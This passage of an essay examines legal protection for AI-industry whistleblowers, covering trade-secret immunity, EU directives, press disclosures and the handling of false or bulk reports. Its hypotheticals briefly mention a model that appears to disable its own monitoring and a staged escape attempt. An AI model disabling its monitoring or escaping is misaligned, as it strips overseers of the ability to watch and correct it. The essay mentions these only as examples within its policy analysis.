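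The court blocked Clearsulting's contract claim against Pircio only as far as it concerned protected disclosures, partly because his employment contract incorporated the immunity. It left other contract claims, claims under Ohio law, and Pircio's own retaliation claims to the state courts.

The immunity also does not cover using the secrets for other purposes. In *Sorensen v. Polukoff*, a federal court in Utah applied it to disclosures to a lawyer and the Department of Justice about suspected health-care fraud, but not to the alleged use of the same information to attract patients and encourage malpractice suits.

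These are mostly early rulings by trial courts, which other judges need not follow, but they suggest some precautions. A worker should speak to a lawyer before copying anything, take only what bears on the suspected violation, and keep a record of who has received it. It may be safer to take nothing and tell investigators exactly which files to request, unless there is good reason to fear that the company will destroy them.

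### Trade secrets in European law

EU law gives whistleblowers broader protection from liability. Article 5 of the 2016 Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to reject a trade-secret claim if the defendant disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and to protect the general public interest. It also protects disclosures made in exercising freedom of expression, including through the media.

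"Misconduct" and "wrongdoing" may include conduct that breaks no law, so a tester who revealed that a company had knowingly ignored a serious danger would have a reasonable argument under Article 5. The article protects against trade-secret claims but does not stop an employer from firing the tester.

Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive protects workers from liability in lawsuits over trade secrets, copyright, confidentiality and data protection, but only if they reasonably thought the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of EU law. Authorities that receive trade secrets may use or disclose them only as far as proper follow-up requires.

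The same directive protects whistleblowers from liability for obtaining the information unless doing so was a separate crime, such as hacking. This protection also covers property and contract claims, so an employee in Dublin who copies a relevant report from a folder they normally use is in a stronger position than Loftus was.

### A company's copyright in its documents

A company normally owns the copyright in what its employees write for work, including test reports and internal messages. The American trade-secret immunity does not prevent a copyright claim. But copyright protects the wording of a document rather than the facts in it, so a whistleblower can describe a test result in their own words without infringing copyright.

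Copying an excerpt for a regulator would often be fair use, which permits some copying for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and research. Copying an entire archive would be harder to justify. A company must generally register the copyright before suing, and it cannot collect statutory damages or legal fees for an unpublished document if the infringement began before registration. This makes many internal documents a poor basis for a copyright lawsuit.

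Companies have tried to use copyright to suppress embarrassing documents. In 2003, Diebold, a maker of voting machines, demanded that websites remove leaked employee emails about flaws in its machines. In *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* (2004), a federal court in California ruled that publishing some of the emails was fair use and that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its copyright claim. The ruling protected people who published the emails, but it would not have protected an employee against a claim for breaking a promise of confidentiality.

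### Reports that a company infringes copyright

A whistleblower may also want to report that an AI company is infringing other people's rights. In October 2024, Suchir Balaji, a researcher who had left OpenAI that August, told the *New York Times* that he believed the company had broken copyright law by training ChatGPT on copyrighted material. He published an essay explaining why he doubted that such training was fair use, while OpenAI maintained that it was. Balaji died that November, and San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. No court considered whether the law protected his statements.

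Copyright infringement violates federal law, so an employee who confidentially reports it to an American official can use the trade-secret immunity. California's general whistleblower statute should also protect the report. Neither protects an interview with a newspaper. But Balaji's essay drew largely on published research, and trade-secret law does not stop a former employee from discussing public facts or giving a legal opinion.

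Official channels are poorly suited to copyright complaints because copyright owners, rather than regulators, usually enforce their rights. An employee might want to tell an author whose books the company has copied, but section 1833(b) would not protect that disclosure because the author is neither an official nor an attorney. Telling the author's lawyer in confidence might qualify, since the section covers disclosure to "an attorney" without specifying whose. Courts do not appear to have tested this literal reading. An employee would do better to consult their own lawyer and, if a lawsuit is already under way, testify under a court order that protects confidential information.

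### Limiting what leaves the company

Lawmakers have several ways to let investigators see evidence without giving it to everyone.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on recipients | The US immunity covers only officials and attorneys | An official may have no power over a lawful danger |
| Redaction | A company or whistleblower removes sensitive details | The missing details may be the best evidence |
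| Necessity | The EU directive protects what a worker reasonably thinks necessary to reveal a breach | Workers may not know what investigators need |
| Secure channels | An authority receives files through a protected system | The worker still has to get the files out safely |
| Access to lawyers | A lawyer reviews the evidence first | Few lawyers can interpret AI test data |

Limiting recipients is probably the most useful of these, because agencies already handle valuable secrets. Katyal's example is the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews confidential manufacturing methods and clinical data. American freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets from release, and a company may be able to claim compensation if the government discloses them. These rules cannot prevent theft, though. In a breach discovered in 2015, hackers stole the personal records of more than 21 million people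 from the federal personnel office. Agencies therefore should not collect model weights merely because a whistleblower offers them.

SB 53 reduces workers' need to copy some documents. Glassman's *California's SB 53 A New Era of Frontier AI Transparency and Accountability* explains that developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish but must explain the redactions and keep the original content for at least five years. An employee who believes a redaction conceals a false statement could tell the attorney general where to look without taking the original.

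### Whether the law should protect disclosures to the press

Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that protection should depend on the warning rather than the channel, and criticizes American law for punishing workers who choose the wrong audience. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), for instance, a federal appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had fired for speaking to a Seattle newspaper. The auditors could have been protected if they had taken the same concerns to a federal agency.

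American civil servants already have more freedom, and can sometimes warn the press about a danger if the information is not classified and no statute forbids its release. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to remove marshals from some long-distance flights to save on hotel costs. The government dropped the plan after the story appeared, and later fired him. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that he had not lost whistleblower protection, because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure.

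Publicity can also work where official powers are weak. OpenAI abandoned its threat to departing employees' equity after Vox reported on it, before any regulator had acted. An official warned about a legal but dangerous model may be unable to act, while customers and legislators can respond to a news story. Katyal notes that Christopher Wylie risked liability for breaking an NDA when he exposed the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, and that his disclosure prompted several federal inquiries.

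The argument against protection is that nobody can withdraw a published secret. An official can keep an attack method confidential, but a newspaper would expose it to criminals, competitors and foreign governments. A worker who sees only part of a project may also misunderstand it, and the company may be unable to correct the story without revealing more secrets. S. 1792 protects warnings about danger only when they go to appropriate officials or people inside the company. Bullock and Arnold think this limit is sensible, though they acknowledge that it excludes journalists and watchdog groups.

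Responsible journalists often withhold dangerous details, but a legal right cannot depend on every recipient being responsible. The worker also takes most of the legal risk, because the First Amendment often protects journalists who publish lawfully obtained information of public concern, even when their source broke the law.

The best compromise would protect a worker who gives the press a general warning after an authority has failed to act within a fixed period, or when the danger is imminent. Article 15 of the EU's directive takes roughly this approach for breaches of EU law. For AI, the protection should cover the conclusion of a safety test and evidence that the company ignored it, but not model weights or usable attack instructions, because preventing an attack is a much stronger reason for secrecy than sparing a company embarrassment.

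### Three files

In Bullock and Arnold's example, a company found that its model could attack critical infrastructure, released it with weak safeguards and misreported the test results. Suppose the tester has a two-page summary of the results, the raw test logs and a copy of the model weights, and wants to send all three to California's attorney general.

The summary is the easiest file to justify disclosing because it contradicts the company's public statements, so the tester can reasonably suspect a violation of law. The immunity should apply if the tester sends the summary in confidence and only to report that suspected violation. Before sending it, the tester could remove technical details that do not affect the conclusion and have a lawyer check the file.

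The logs are a harder case because they may be the only proof that the summary is accurate, but they could also contain working attack instructions and other companies' data. The immunity can cover disclosing them if they help to report the suspected lawbreaking. The tester would do best to send the summary first, say where the logs are and explain what they would prove. The attorney general could then request the logs from the company or arrange a secure way to receive them. If the tester fears that the company will delete them, a lawyer may be able to seek a court order to preserve them.

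A tester reporting that an AI company lied about its tests would make a serious mistake by sending officials the model's weights. The weights would not show whether the company had lied, and officials who wanted to run the model could ask the company for supervised access. The tester might also have had to bypass security controls to copy the weights, which could break computer-crime law whatever their motive. A court would find it much harder to believe that the tester took the company's most valuable asset solely to report a misleading statement.

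If the company had followed its safety framework and said nothing publicly about the test, the trade-secret immunity might not cover even the summary. The tester could warn the attorney general in general terms, without revealing the method or detailed results, and ask a lawyer whether the company had broken any law. A tester in Dublin who reasonably suspected that the company had failed to manage a systemic risk under the AI Act could send the AI Office the summary, and the logs if they reasonably seemed necessary, but it would almost never be necessary to send the weights.

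## False, mistaken and abusive reports

Any channel for reporting dangerous AI models will receive some mistaken reports and a few dishonest ones. The two kinds have different causes and need different responses, though companies often call both abuse.

| Problem | Example at an AI developer | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A tester reports an escape attempt that colleagues had staged as an exercise | Explain the mistake and close the report |
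| Weak evidence | An engineer has one alarming screenshot and no access to the logs | Ask questions and find the logs |
| Personal grievance | A researcher who missed a promotion reports a manager's shortcuts | Check the facts and handle the grievance separately |
| Knowing falsehood | Someone forges a test result to stop a launch | Discipline or a legal penalty |
| Mass filing for rewards | Someone sends thousands of tips, hoping that one earns an award | Merge duplicates and limit access to awards |
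| Passing secrets to a rival | An employee gives training methods to a competitor and calls it a safety report | A trade-secret claim |

A fine appropriate for someone who forges evidence would deter an engineer with a screenshot from reporting what may be a serious problem. Dismissing every report from someone with a grudge would also be a mistake, because people who have fallen out with a manager are sometimes the only ones willing to report that manager. People who took part in wrongdoing can also report it accurately. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 case studies were complicit in what they reported.

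### How many reports are unfounded

Nobody appears to have published a rate of false reports for AI companies. The best evidence comes from ordinary corporate hotlines. NAVEX, which runs Anthropic's reporting system, publishes yearly benchmarks for its customers. In most recent years, the median company substantiated a little over 40% of the reports it received.

A report can go unsubstantiated for reasons other than being false. An investigator may be unable to reach an anonymous reporter, or may find that the logs no longer exist. The report may also be accurate but describe conduct that breaks no rule. If an engineer at OpenAI correctly reports weak safeguards and the company decides that executives had accepted the risk, it might record the concern as unsubstantiated. A warning about a future danger is even harder to classify, since the company may fix the problem before anyone learns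 whether the danger was real.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used NAVEX's records to study nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference, later had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over three years. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, so the hotlines may not have caused the difference. But the result is evidence against the common assumption that a company with many reports must have unusually bad conduct or unusually difficult staff.

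Government channels that offer rewards attract a different mix of reports. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counted about 27,000 whistleblower tips, including about 12,000 (44%) from just two people. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Tips from everyone else rose from roughly 11,000 to 15,000, a larger increase than the overall total shows.

The SEC does not give the two people's motives or say how many of their tips were false. It also denied awards to 275 people that year, but a denial is poor evidence of dishonesty because the SEC turns people down for reasons such as repeating information it already had or sending information its staff never used.

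### What each filter costs honest reporters

Most whistleblower laws require a reasonable belief, which protects honest mistakes and excludes wild guesses. But someone who sees only part of a project may need to open more files or question colleagues to make their belief reasonable, and either could reveal that they are preparing a report. Waiting for better evidence can also reduce a whistleblower's award from the SEC, which cut eight awards in the 2025 fiscal year for unreasonable delay.

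A good-faith requirement is easier to meet if it means only that the reporter sincerely believes the report. It is much harder to meet if a court or company treats it as a test of motive, because an employer can nearly always find an old complaint about pay or an angry message to a colleague to use as evidence of a grudge. Congress removed this problem for civil servants by making their motives irrelevant to whether a disclosure is protected, and other whistleblower laws would be better with the same rule.

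Article 23 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to penalise people who "knowingly reported or publicly disclosed false information", and to provide for compensation for the damage they cause. These penalties require proof that the reporter knew the information was false, so a tester who honestly misreads a log should be safe. However, countries can weaken that assurance. Germany's law also makes reporters liable for damage from grossly negligent false reports, so a tester deciding whether to report an ambiguous result might reasonably worry that a court would later find them grossly negligent.

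In the United States, it is also a crime to deliberately lie to a federal agency, and people who want an SEC award must sign their tip under penalty of perjury. Those who also want to stay anonymous must file through a lawyer. This requirement probably deters some fabricated tips, but it also deters honest people who cannot find or afford a lawyer.

Limiting who can receive a report is the best defence against someone using one to pass secrets to a rival, because no sincere safety report needs to go to a competitor. The limits place little burden on honest reporters as long as the permitted recipients can act on what they are told. An official may be unable to act on a danger that breaks no law.

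The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more award claims that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case. It barred five people in the 2025 fiscal year. The rule counts only award claims, so it does little to stop someone from sending thousands of tips. This is probably the right choice, because a rule against persistent tipsters might have excluded Harry Markopolos before anyone took him seriously. Markopolos, one of the few outsiders in Beri and Baker's sample, warned the SEC repeatedly over several years about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

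### SB 53's two standards of belief

The Institute for Law & AI found that SB 53 requires only good faith to use the internal reporting channel but reasonable cause for protection from retaliation. Even a careful employee could therefore use the channel in good faith and be left unprotected.

Suppose a safety engineer finds a log in which a model seems to have disabled its own monitoring. Alarmed, the engineer reports it anonymously that afternoon. But colleagues had staged the incident to test the monitoring, and a note in a shared folder explained this. Only four people had opened the log, so a manager soon works out who made the report, and the company fires the engineer for wasting the safety team's time.

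The engineer sincerely believed the report and was entitled to use the channel. But the company could argue that anyone who had checked the folder would have known the incident was staged, so the engineer lacked reasonable cause. If a court agreed, the engineer would have no retaliation claim under SB 53.

The legislature could fix this by protecting anyone who uses the internal channel in good faith, while keeping the reasonable-cause standard for reports to officials. A careless employee could then raise repeated baseless alarms, which would be annoying, but a company can usually clear up an internal false alarm in a few hours, and it could still discipline someone who lied. A safety engineer who delays a real warning to search shared folders for innocent explanations could do far more harm.

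### AI-written tips and complaints

Schneier on Security's *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program* predicted in October 2024 that people who file tips in bulk for rewards would start using AI, making abuse worse. Evidence from 2026 suggests something similar is happening with lawsuits that private individuals file on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act.

Bantz (2026) reports in *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* that whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 False Claims Act suits in 2025, up from 980 in 2024. Nearly half of the suits since 2024 came from "data miners", outsiders who search public data for signs of fraud. One defence lawyer said complaints that would once have been a paragraph now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations, and were clearly written with AI. A former prosecutor thought the government was becoming overwhelmed.

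Most of the people Bantz quotes defend companies against such suits, so they have reason to emphasise the bad ones. The Justice Department has responded more positively, with a programme that invites data miners to explain their methods so that it can find the reliable ones. The government can misread data too. One lawyer described a client that received a subpoena because the government had misinterpreted figures that made the company look unusual.

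Other public bodies describe similar pressure. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) responds to a growing volume of freedom-of-information requests in Britain, some of which misquote the law. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* found that, in a small sample of consumer disputes, AI appeared to have written or heavily assisted up to a third of responses to the service's initial assessments. Some were helpful, but staff spent considerable time checking others. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* describes 84 cases in 11 countries in which public bodies or credible observers blamed AI for a surge in requests or claims.

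AI's contribution to the increase is less certain. In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum collected monthly figures from a dozen British complaint bodies and found a broad rise, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role. None of this evidence concerns safety reports from AI workers, but a channel for AI safety reports would face the same problem if it were open to the public, especially if it paid rewards.

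Rejecting tips because AI helped write them would be a bad solution. An engineer may use a model to explain technical evidence to a lawyer, or to write in a second language. A model can also remove writing habits that might identify an anonymous author. Staff should judge a tip by the details they can check, such as the name of the model it concerns, the date of a test and where the company keeps the results.

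### Sorting a hundred reports

Suppose an agency receives 100 reports about AI developers, of which 10 describe serious problems. Its first review passes 90% of the serious reports and 20% of the other 90, so investigators receive nine serious reports and 18 others. They find a serious problem in only a third of these 27 cases, but the agency has missed just one of the 10 serious reports.

A stricter review might pass 70% of the serious reports and 10% of the others. Investigators would then have 16 cases, seven of them serious. The agency would avoid nine fruitless investigations but miss two more serious problems. If each investigation takes a week, the stricter review is worthwhile only when missing a serious problem does less harm than losing about four and a half weeks of work. It is clearly not worthwhile when the problem is a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

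Now suppose that bulk filers add 900 worthless reports and the agency's review works as before.

| Review | Reports received | Sent to investigators | Serious cases sent | Serious cases missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First review | 100 | 27 | 9 | 1 |
| Stricter review | 100 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| First review | 1,000 | 207 | 9 | 1 |
| Stricter review | 1,000 | 106 | 7 | 3 |

Even the stricter review now leads to almost four times as many investigations as the original one, and it still misses three serious cases. The agency would do better to take bulk submissions out before the main review, by grouping near-identical tips and reading a sample from anyone who sends hundreds. It should not delete the rest unread, because one of them might contain something new.

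AI could help with this sorting. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* suggests using it to group submissions by how specific and verifiable their allegations are. But a bulk filer can use AI to invent specific details, while a real insider may leave details out to avoid being identified. An agency that uses such a system should have a person check some of the rejected tips. It should also ask anonymous reporters questions through a secure inbox before closing a promising but vague report.

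Sorting reports also achieves little without enough investigators. The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly 19% more than the year before, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm. Its enforcement actions fell from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC's leaders say they do not measure success by the number of cases. But Beri and Baker found that doubt about whether anyone would act discouraged many whistleblowers, so an agency that leaves good tips unread may receive fewer of them.

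### How companies misuse reporting channels

Companies can abuse these channels too, for instance by trying to unmask an anonymous reporter. In 2016, Barclays received anonymous letters criticising a recently hired senior employee. Its chief executive, Jes Staley, thought the letters were an unfair personal attack and asked the bank's security team to identify an author. British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and he kept his job. Staley may have been sincere, which is why people embarrassed by a report should not decide whether it is malicious.

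An AI developer may not need a security team to identify who made a report, because it can check who opened a test log. Companies need access records to help catch people stealing model weights. They could keep that use separate by requiring an independent officer to approve any search connected with a report, and by recording every request.

A company can also send a complaint to the person it accuses, even by accident, for example when a safety report goes to the executive who approved the release. The safety claim may likewise go unexamined if the company treats the report as a personal grievance and human resources settles the dispute without anyone checking the model. Technical staff outside the reporter's chain of command should check the claim before anyone decides that the dispute is personal.

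Investigations of the reporter are harder to judge. An employee who reports a danger may also have leaked documents or harassed a colleague, and the report should not give them immunity for that. But almost anyone's messages contain some breach of policy if an investigator reads enough of them, so a company that starts looking only after a report will often find a reason to dismiss the person. The company should use a separate investigator, explain in writing what prompted the inquiry, and show that it treats other employees the same way. Any dismissal while the report is open should require approval from a reviewer who does not answer to the accused managers.

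### Safeguards against both kinds of abuse

Some protections help both reporters and the people they accuse. The EU directive requires confidentiality for both and preserves the accused person's right to a defence. Its Article 23 penalises companies that hinder reports, retaliate, bring vexatious lawsuits or reveal a reporter's identity. Having someone independent examine the evidence before anyone loses a job helps protect managers from forged accusations and engineers from invented misconduct charges.

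The same independent person should decide whether a report was a lie. The company should have to show that the reporter knew the report was false, not just that investigators could not confirm it. Otherwise a company could fail to investigate properly and then punish the reporter for the lack of proof.

Companies and agencies could also publish how many reports they confirmed, disproved, left unresolved or found to be deliberately false. They should count reporters as well as reports, since two people can account for almost half of a year's tips. Debevoise expects companies' growing use of AI agents to bring more internal complaints and outside reports, so these figures would soon be useful. Companies would have a weaker case for excluding contractors and most employees from protection if deliberate falsehoods were rare, and legislators would know to spend more on checking reports if they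 were common.
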